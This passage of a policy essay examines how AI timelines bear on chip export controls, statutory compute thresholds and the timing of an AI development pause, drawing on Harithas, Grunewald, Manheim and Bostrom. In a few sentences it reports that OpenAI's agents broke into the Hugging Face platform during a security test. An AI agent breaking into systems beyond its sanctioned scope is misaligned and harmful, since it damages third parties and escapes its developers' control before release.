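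These bills suit different timelines. If the chip ban took effect at the end of 2026, it would last until at least mid-2028, covering the period in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher, but Congress could let it lapse long before the 2040s. Restrictions on equipment take years to have much effect, so they make more sense to someone who expects the competition to last into the 2030s.

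### The gap in compute

Barath Harithas argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that compute is the right measure of whether the controls work. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The gap in computing power would be wider, because the American chips are better. These totals leave out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

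The Chinese total consists mainly of about 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei. American-designed chips therefore made up nearly 60% of China's legal supply three years after the controls began. The projection assumed that deliveries would continue through 2025, so the true figure may be lower because H20 sales were interrupted.

China's own production is small by comparison. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and should fall to 2.2% in 2027. Chinese capacity could still grow over those two years. If Nvidia's quadrupled, for example, these percentages would imply that Chinese capacity grew by two thirds. James reports that Chinese chips are taking over the home market, which is compatible with a falling share of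 world production if Nvidia sells little in China and much more elsewhere.

The same paper doubts that the controls can keep China behind for long, because export controls have historically done little to stop technology from spreading in the long run. But its figures imply that the gap in production will more than double by 2027. A reader who expects transformative AI in 2028 would give more weight to those figures, while one who expects it in 2045 would give more weight to the historical record.

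### When would the controls matter most?

Harithas thinks the controls do least in the near term, which is nearly the opposite of the usual view. In his view, China needs only one company with enough chips to match the best American models, and it can manage that with a much smaller national total. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4. The largest American training clusters had about 100,000 when Harithas wrote, and he thought China could match those and probably keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It could do so by combining smuggled chips, weaker Nvidia chips and Huawei chips.

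He argues that this approach stops working if a single frontier model needs millions of chips, which he expects by 2030. A country would then need an industry that could supply them reliably. The controls would therefore have their greatest effect at the time when, under the usual argument, they would be losing their value.

But his "long run" starts around 2030, which still counts as a short timeline here. He does not predict that the controls will hold in 2045, and he lists several ways China might get round them, including new kinds of chip, training spread across several data centres and algorithms that need less compute. China became the leading maker of electric cars without first mastering the petrol engine, and he thinks it could skip a stage in chipmaking too. In his view, the controls would do little against AI that arrives in 2027 and a good deal against AI that arrives around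 2030, but their effect after that is uncertain. All of this depends on training runs continuing to grow.

In 2025 the researcher David Manheim argued that export controls mattered little on any timeline. If AI took off before 2028, it was too late to change where the chips would be, since new factories take years to build. If AI developed gradually, it would spread everywhere before differences in growth gave any country a decisive advantage. He also thought chips would keep moving to wherever they were most profitable, so a ban would work like a tax and take more and more effort to enforce. He expected the countries that made the best use of AI to gain the most, whoever owned the hardware.

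Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking, replied that Manheim had treated restrictions on chips and on chipmaking equipment as if they took effect equally fast. A company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them. A ban on chips therefore affects new models after about one to two and a half years, and the running of existing models sooner. Restrictions on equipment take longer because they first have to reduce the output of chip factories. Grunewald estimated that new equipment restrictions introduced in 2025 would begin to affect Chinese AI around 2030.

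Another analyst of chip policy objected that Manheim considered only two timelines. He thought China could probably close much of the manufacturing gap after 2035 but not before, leaving a decade in which the controls might matter a great deal. He also argued that the total number of chips matters even when the best models are equally good, because a country with ten times as much compute could run about ten times as many AI agents.

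This last point is also a serious objection to Harithas. China may be able to train a competitive model by concentrating chips in one laboratory, but it still needs chips to run the model. If most of the economic or military benefit comes from running AI at scale, a three-to-one disadvantage hurts China immediately, and the controls are useful sooner than he suggests.

Manheim accepted much of this. He agreed that renting chips abroad was a poor substitute for owning them and that controls on chip exports probably did matter, but he remained doubtful about policies to move chip production. He also pointed out that a policy that began to affect equipment in 2030 would be useless to people who expected the decisive events by then. He concluded that the question was unclear.

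Contrary to the usual argument, he also suggested that the controls may do the most damage if AI is very close. The most urgent task may then be for governments to cooperate to keep AI under control, and a fight over hardware could make that harder. Whether this is right depends on whether the US and China would cooperate without the controls, and on whether the controls might give China a reason to negotiate or provide a means of verifying an agreement.

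Given the delays Grunewald estimates, the November 2026 rule would begin to affect new Chinese models between late 2027 and the spring of 2029, and new equipment restrictions would take until about 2031. If Lifland and colleagues are right that transformative AI will arrive in 2027, most of the benefit must come from controls that are already several years old. Abolishing those controls now would not help China train many new models by then, although China could run more copies of the models it has. So the choice between tighter and looser rules matters less on the shortest timelines than the standard argument suggests, and more for AI that arrives around 2029 or later.

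### How long could China remain behind?

Whether export controls still help if transformative AI comes late depends mainly on lithography. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells and which China has been unable to buy since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses an older generation of ASML machines and exposes each layer several times to get finer patterns. SMIC used this method to make 7-nanometre chips in 2022, sooner than experts had thought possible, but the method is slower and produces more faulty chips.

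Grunewald thought the method would probably reach its limit at what the industry calls 2 or 1.4 nanometres. He expected China to lack EUV machines for at least another five years, and plausibly well into the 2030s. A Chinese lithography company founded 23 years earlier still had almost no market share and had not produced even the previous generation of advanced machine. He concluded that the controls could affect China's access to compute well into the 2030s, or even the 2040s.

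Harithas was less confident that China would stay behind. He reported claims that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and aimed to produce 5-nanometre chips in 2026, with large-scale manufacturing in 2027. He also warned that outsiders might learn of a Chinese breakthrough one or two years late, because China has good reason to hide it.

Manheim expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production if the competition lasted beyond 2035. Grunewald answered with an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. China would be spending more than half as much as the other four combined, which seems to fit a slow catch-up about as well as a lasting gap.

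### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-sufficiency?

On long timelines, the controls do harm only if they cause China to make its own chips sooner or better than it otherwise would have.

Jin and colleagues point out that China had made technological self-reliance a national priority before 2022, in its 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016. They also cite earlier research suggesting that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. Both can be true, since a government may pursue an existing goal harder when a foreign supplier becomes unreliable.

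Their own evidence is a count of how often developers copied, or "forked", public software projects related to language models in order to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, average weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around restrictions on chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute.

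These are associations, and the timing makes them hard to interpret. ChatGPT came out in the same year as the first broad controls and gave developers everywhere a new reason to work on language models. China had already promoted open-source AI before the controls. An increase in copied software is also weak evidence of whether a country can manufacture advanced chips.

Some critics argue that scarcity has made Chinese AI stronger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article's claim that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. But an efficient company would presumably do even better with more chips. The controls would have helped China overall only if they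 caused efficiency gains that outweighed the loss of compute.

The events of 2026 may be more informative. If the controls had been the main reason China pursued its own chips, partly relaxing them should have brought imports back. American companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, so there were presumably customers, but Beijing let very few into the country. Perhaps it would have protected its own manufacturers anyway, in which case the controls caused little of the drive for self-sufficiency. Or perhaps years of changing American rules had convinced it that foreign supplies were unsafe, in which case the controls did harm, but lifting them now would not undo much of it.

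Either explanation weakens the argument for relaxing the rules on long timelines, because American companies might not recover the Chinese market even if their government let them sell there. The lost sales may also cost less than they appear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty companies which found that the controls had not harmed innovation. Manheim noted in 2025 that Western customers were already buying as much as Nvidia could make, so chips not sold to China were sold to someone else. This would change if demand for AI fell, which is more likely if transformative AI is far away. Equipment makers are more exposed to the loss of Chinese sales. Faisal reports that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

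### Does the recommendation reverse?

Even if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, they may do harm only if transformative AI arrives within a certain period. Suppose they make China self-sufficient in chips in 2037 instead of 2042. If transformative AI arrives between those years, China is better off than it would have been without the controls. If it arrives in 2050, China would have been self-sufficient either way. The harm lasts longer only if the early start gives Chinese companies a lasting advantage, such as foreign customers who never return to American suppliers. Something like this may have happened with satellites.

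The controls can also be worth keeping for someone who thinks transformative AI is probably far off. Suppose they are worth 10 if it arrives within five years and 4 if it arrives in the ten years after that, and do harm L if it arrives later. With the probabilities of 20%, 35% and 45% used earlier, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 = 3.4 and the expected harm is 0.45L. The controls are worth keeping unless L is greater than 3.4/0.45, or about 7.6.

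A person persuaded by Harithas might instead put the value at 2 in the first period and 8 in the second. The benefits are then 0.2 × 2 + 0.35 × 8 = 3.2, and the largest acceptable harm is about 7.1. These two people disagree about when the controls matter most, but with a distribution this broad they would give almost the same advice. The values are only illustrative, but they show that an opponent needs to argue for a large and lasting harm in the 2040s, and there is little evidence of one so far.

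For finished chips, the dispute is therefore mainly over whether export controls help more if transformative AI comes soon or if it comes later. Harithas expects the controls to matter more as training runs grow, the usual argument is that they matter less as China catches up, and Manheim suspects that they are most harmful when AI is closest. The recommendation could still reverse with the timeline if a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a permanent advantage that they would not otherwise have had.

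The timeline mostly changes what restrictions on chipmaking equipment can achieve. New restrictions would come too late if transformative AI arrives before about 2030, but over the following decade they could slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency, which critics of the chip ban fear most. Someone with long timelines might therefore want to sell China more chips while continuing to withhold the machines that make them.

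## How long does a compute threshold stay useful?

A compute threshold applies to developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, whereas export controls restrict who can buy computing power. Even supporters of a compute threshold accept that a fixed number goes out of date, so the policy's value seems to depend on whether transformative AI arrives before that happens.

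Developers can estimate the number of operations before they start training a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶.

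Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model is likely to be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, explains that compute is attractive because there are accepted ways to measure it, developers know the figure in advance, and outsiders may be able to check it. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year.

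### Who the laws cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI after the training stage, describes the extra obligations this presumption brings, which include testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. A developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

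California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller companies above the threshold must publish a high-level transparency report and, like the large ones, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

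California's threshold is harder to change than the EU's. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly (2025) summary of the amendments. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency set the threshold from 2027.

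New York's RAISE Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the statute itself. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count New York and Illinois among the states that have adopted frameworks like California's.

### How quickly the number goes out of date

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If efficiency grows g-fold each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/gᵗ after t years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put g at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty so they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks.

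At that rate, a sixfold drop each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁶/6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two years and 10²⁶/6⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²², after five. A high-end gaming graphics card can sustain very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so eight of them could complete the later training run in about six months. A threshold low enough to cover that model would apply to hobbyists.

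The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For more recent systems, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of threefold to sixtyfold growth a year.

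| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 2 years | After 5 years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (doubling every 16 months) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 7 months |

*All rows start from a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.*

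The sixtyfold rate can't plausibly last five years, because it would bring the compute needed down to 10¹⁷ operations, which a laptop can do in about a day. But even the slowest rate is a problem for a threshold fixed by statute. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which broadly favours SB 53, uses the 16-month figure to argue that the state will have to update the law repeatedly.

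California's lead time makes this worse. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature passes it that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the capability that took 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 passed would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴. A new threshold of 10²⁵ would be about six times too high to cover it.

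### When ordinary models cross the threshold

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as chips get cheaper and training budgets grow. A company that trains with 10²⁵ operations today and triples its compute every year will pass 10²⁶ in just over two years. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives this as the reason for the annual review.

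David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made the same objection to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would set the threshold at 10²⁵. In October he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). At the end of November he added that 10²⁵ was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that the costs would favor rich laboratories over smaller competitors (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

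It is less clear that covering those models would be a mistake. With sixfold yearly gains, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in two years will be as capable as one that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ today. That is more than the roughly 10²⁷ that Sacks associates with today's leading models, so the model will be ordinary only compared with its competitors then.

A compute threshold should fall as algorithms improve if a certain level of ability is dangerous whoever has it, but it should follow the frontier, and may have to rise, if the danger comes mainly from models that are ahead of everyone's defences. A single threshold can't address both dangers for long. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition at the frontier, but it also includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require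 further legislation.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The decay calculation suggests that thresholds suit short timelines, because a number chosen now should still be roughly right in two or three years. This became doubtful on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. The company's chief science officer published the figure in an article on measuring AI progress, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish discussed what it meant for regulation. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

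He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Anthropic supported SB 53 with its present threshold but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

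The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic's most powerful models fall below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the training that follows the initial run, so Anthropic isn't leaving out a large amount of compute. But Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs, points out in a reply that "most" models could exclude Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient. An equally good model would then take about 10²⁶ operations, right at California's threshold.

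Anthropic could also still be covered as a company, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. But transparency reports are required for individual models. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified *frontier* model, so a highly capable model below the 10²⁶ threshold can be deployed without a report even if its developer has other duties under the law.

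Even on this cautious reading, the threshold failed to cover some frontier models within about fifteen months of the law's passage. This seriously weakens the view that thresholds work on short timelines. A threshold can be wrong from the start if outsiders have to guess how much compute companies use, which companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons.

Short timelines may also make a compute threshold go out of date sooner. Many forecasts of early transformative AI depend on AI speeding up the research that improves algorithms. McCandlish expects this to accelerate progress even if training runs don't grow much. If the present pace doubled on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would improve 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, and what took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about eight months instead of fifteen. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 for this reason should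 not assume that a threshold will go out of date at the historical rate until then.

### Compute used after training

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses during inference, when it answers questions. Developers can let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this can greatly change a model's risks without any additional training. One customer may run a model with a thousand times as much computation as another customer does, but a training threshold treats the model the same way in both cases.

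Ord's 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argued that a rapid shift towards inference could derail governance based on training compute thresholds. It distinguished computation used to run the finished model from computation used during training, for example when a model works through many problems and learns from its successes. California's definition counts the second kind, because its total includes reinforcement learning, but it does not count the first.

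There are other ways to stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an old model into a larger one. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which transfers much of the large model's ability using a fraction of the compute. California partly addresses this by adding fine-tuning compute to that of the original training run, but fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and so rarely pushes a model over the threshold.

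Compute remains relevant to regulators despite the shift to inference, since anyone running a powerful model at scale needs a lot of chips. But the shift means regulators would have to monitor how people use large data centres as well as what developers train in them. *Beyond Training* reports that even the most detailed defence of the EU's threshold leaves this as an open problem.

### Other ways to decide whom to regulate

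The simplest fix is to let regulators change the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes using thresholds to trigger a pause, recommends that regulators revise them quickly and calibrate them against tests of what models can do. This would help for some years, but *The Closing Window* warns that a falling threshold eventually reaches training runs that fit on small clusters nobody monitors. Proposed treaties that would cap compute face the same problem.

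Another option is to regulate capabilities directly, so that better algorithms don't make the rule outdated. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The bill would still use compute to decide which models count as frontier.

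A capability rule can't easily replace the compute threshold altogether. Developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. *Toward a Global Regime* rejects evaluations as the main trigger for a pause because they can miss such dangers. SB 53 also directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check and that developers can apply before training, and compute fits these criteria better than capability does.

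Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, may be a compromise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so developers can't use them to evade the limit. But Kaplan (2026) cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to seek improvements from reinforcement learning instead.

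A broader score, like the one Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, could include those improvements. In late 2025 they found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the leading developers would all cross a capability threshold within four or five months. However, the score reduces ability to a single number, and benchmarks quickly become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models.

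Governments could also regulate companies by size. *The California Report* considers general developer-level thresholds undesirable at present, and revenue is a poor guide to danger because a start-up may train a riskier model than a large company does. SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which companies above the compute threshold face heavier duties, which is more defensible because it limits the burden on small firms. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Such standards would make the choice of threshold less important, but they would also extend regulation to the small developers Sacks worries about.

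### A threshold as a first filter

The researcher Sara Hooker has called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and danger is uncertain and changes quickly. *The California Report* and *Beyond Training* accept much of this criticism, but support using a threshold only as an easy-to-apply first filter for models that regulators should examine more closely.

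Using compute only as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it measures danger badly, but it makes a threshold that is too high harder to defend. A closer look can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but nobody takes a closer look at a dangerous model that stays below it. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and impose light duties. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can add models that fall below it. California has neither safeguard, so Anthropic's disclosure is a stronger argument for changing California's law than for abandoning thresholds.

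How much harm an outdated threshold does on long timelines depends mainly on what it requires of developers who cross it. Suppose a threshold does 10 units of good if transformative AI comes soon, and 0.5 units of harm if it comes late, because some companies write unnecessary reports. The threshold then does more good than harm on average if the probability of short timelines is above 0.5/10.5, or about 5%. If developers instead had to wait for a licence, and the harm were 10 units, that probability would have to be above 50%.

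Existing American laws impose relatively light burdens. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had passed. These laws may still be useful if transformative AI is far away. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and reports from the 2020s could help legislators write better rules in the 2030s even if the original compute threshold has become useless.

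On a longer timeline, the compute thresholds in these laws become less feasible because they gradually lose their ability to identify dangerous models, but they do little harm. A threshold could work on short timelines if regulators set it low and kept lowering it, though perhaps for less time than past progress suggests. The recommendation might truly reverse for a costly licensing scheme whose threshold only a legislature could change, since the scheme could prevent a catastrophe in 2028 but burden ordinary software companies by 2045.

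## Is it better to pause AI development now, later or not at all?

A compute threshold mostly decides which developers must report on their models and test them. A pause makes developers stop or slow down, so it could prevent more harm, but a badly timed one would also do more damage. "Pause" can mean that a government stops companies from training larger models, releasing finished ones, or using AI to speed up their own research.

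### What an early or a late pause achieves

An early pause gives institutions time to pass good laws and train auditors, for instance. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) note in *Technology Speed Limits* that leading AI laboratories themselves widely accept the case for "buying time" to develop such protections.

The drawback of an early pause is that safety researchers would spend it studying models that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense for this reason in 2023, when an open letter called for one. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or significantly deceive people. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI's aims match what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

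An early pause also uses up political support. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help.

A late pause lets researchers study the dangerous systems themselves, but someone has to recognise when to pause and act in time. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so an AI can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. If AI is doing much of the research by then, models could improve a lot in the months a legislature needs to pass a law.

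### Catch-up growth

Factories would keep making chips during a halt in training, so the available compute would keep growing. Suppose the compute usable for training grows 2.5-fold a year and companies train no large models for two years. When they restart, they will have 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as much compute as when they stopped. They can use all of it immediately, skipping the models with 2.5 times the compute that they would otherwise have trained after one year. Bostrom calls this an overhang and thinks the sudden advance could be riskier than steady progress, partly because nobody would have had the chance to adapt to the models in between.

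How much time a pause gains depends on how far away dangerous AI was when the pause started. Suppose dangerous AI needs a fixed multiple of today's compute and nothing else.

| Compute needed, relative to today | Arrival without a halt | Arrival with a two-year halt from today | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 6 months | 2 years | 18 months |
| 2.5 times | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 6.25 times | 2 years | 2 years | none |
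| 15.6 times | 3 years | 3 years | none |

*Illustration only. It ignores the time a training run takes.*

Under these assumptions, the halt delays only AI that would have arrived during it. A halt today would gain time if timelines are very short, but not if they are long.

In practice companies would not catch up completely. They learn from each large model how to train the next, and chipmakers would probably build fewer factories if their customers were not allowed to train. But research on algorithms might continue, and if it tripled efficiency each year during the halt, companies would restart with the equivalent of about 56 times the original compute (6.25 × 9). A pause meant to delay dangerous AI therefore has to cover research or chip production as well, or limit how quickly companies scale up afterwards.

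### How long can one country pause?

A country can pause alone for roughly as long as its lead lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States stopped with a nine-month lead and China continued at its present pace, China would draw level in nine months, and the United States would then have to resume or fall behind. A single company that paused alone would have only a few months before its rivals caught up.

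The limit is approximate. Chinese developers might take longer to catch up if they had no new American models to learn from, or if they ran short of chips. They could catch up sooner by stealing a model's weights.

Bostrom finds this kind of pause, in which the leader "burns" its lead, relatively attractive. It needs no new enforcement agency, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But a leader can use the same lead only once. If it uses up nine months of its lead in 2027 and the dangerous systems appear in 2030, it may have no lead left for another pause.

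### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would be best for people who are alive today. In his basic model they have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine reduces everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. When the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives people longer lives on average if the risk of extinction, x, is below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

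If safety research can reduce the risk, it may be better to wait, although people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it, and let the risk decline continuously at a rate r. Bostrom's formula for the best date then implies that one should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

In the model, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to launch once the risk falls to about 19%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If research cuts the risk by 50% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 3%. If research cuts it by just 1% a year, it is best to launch at any risk below 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly.

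A fuller version separates the years before AGI is possible from a pause between that point and its launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research is slower before AGI exists because researchers don't have the real system to study. Once they do, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, and then much more slowly. He also discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes that each additional year of life is worth slightly less than the one before. These are some of the best pause lengths from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

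| Years until AGI is possible | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

*Length of the pause after AGI becomes possible, if safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then.*

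The pause comes at the end of every timeline, and it is longer when AGI comes sooner because researchers have had less time to reduce the risk beforehand. The exact lengths of the pauses mean little, since the figure of 1.3 years appears so often only because the assumed period of fast safety progress ends then.

In most of Bostrom's scenarios, anyone who could bring AGI forward should do so. If AGI is 20 years away and the risk is 50%, for example, the best plan is to develop it at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The main exceptions are scenarios where AGI is at most about five years away and the risk is 80% or more. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is close to the opposite of halting development today.

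The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. This is much less than the 2.5% in the model. People have about 40 years left on average, but few will die in the next five. With a death rate of 1% in the formula, a world with a 20% risk and 10% annual progress should wait more than eight years instead of eight months.

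The fuller version is less sensitive to this, since it also discounts the future. Bostrom reran it with mortality falling to 0.07% a year, below the real rate, once AGI is possible. At a 50% risk, the best pause was 6.3 years if AGI was five years away and 1.3 years if it was twenty years away. The true death rate lies between his two assumptions, so he probably understates how long to pause on short timelines. The pause is still longer when AGI comes sooner.

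A more serious problem with the advice to pause late is that Bostrom's model assumes all the danger from AGI comes from launching it, so researchers can safely study a finished system in the laboratory for a year. The Hugging Face incident makes this doubtful. Bostrom does consider that the world may become more dangerous as AGI approaches, but he models this as a higher death rate before launch, which shortens the best pause. If an unreleased system could itself cause the catastrophe, it might be better to pause before building it.

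*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found even very long delays could be worthwhile if one counts everyone who might ever live and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. In a comment on the paper, he says he would not defend looking only at existing people as the correct view. The mathematician Olle Häggström still regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). Leaving out future people is central to the conclusion that one should hurry towards AGI, but not to the narrower claim that a month of safety research achieves more once the real system exists.

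### Slow adoption while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology that might cause a disaster. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't go back. Nobody knows beforehand whether one will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. If the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen arrives at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without one reduce the chance to about 8%.

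It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. Private companies will move too fast if they don't bear all the damage themselves.

Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And if the technology will make people very rich anyway, waiting a few years loses only a small part of the total benefit.

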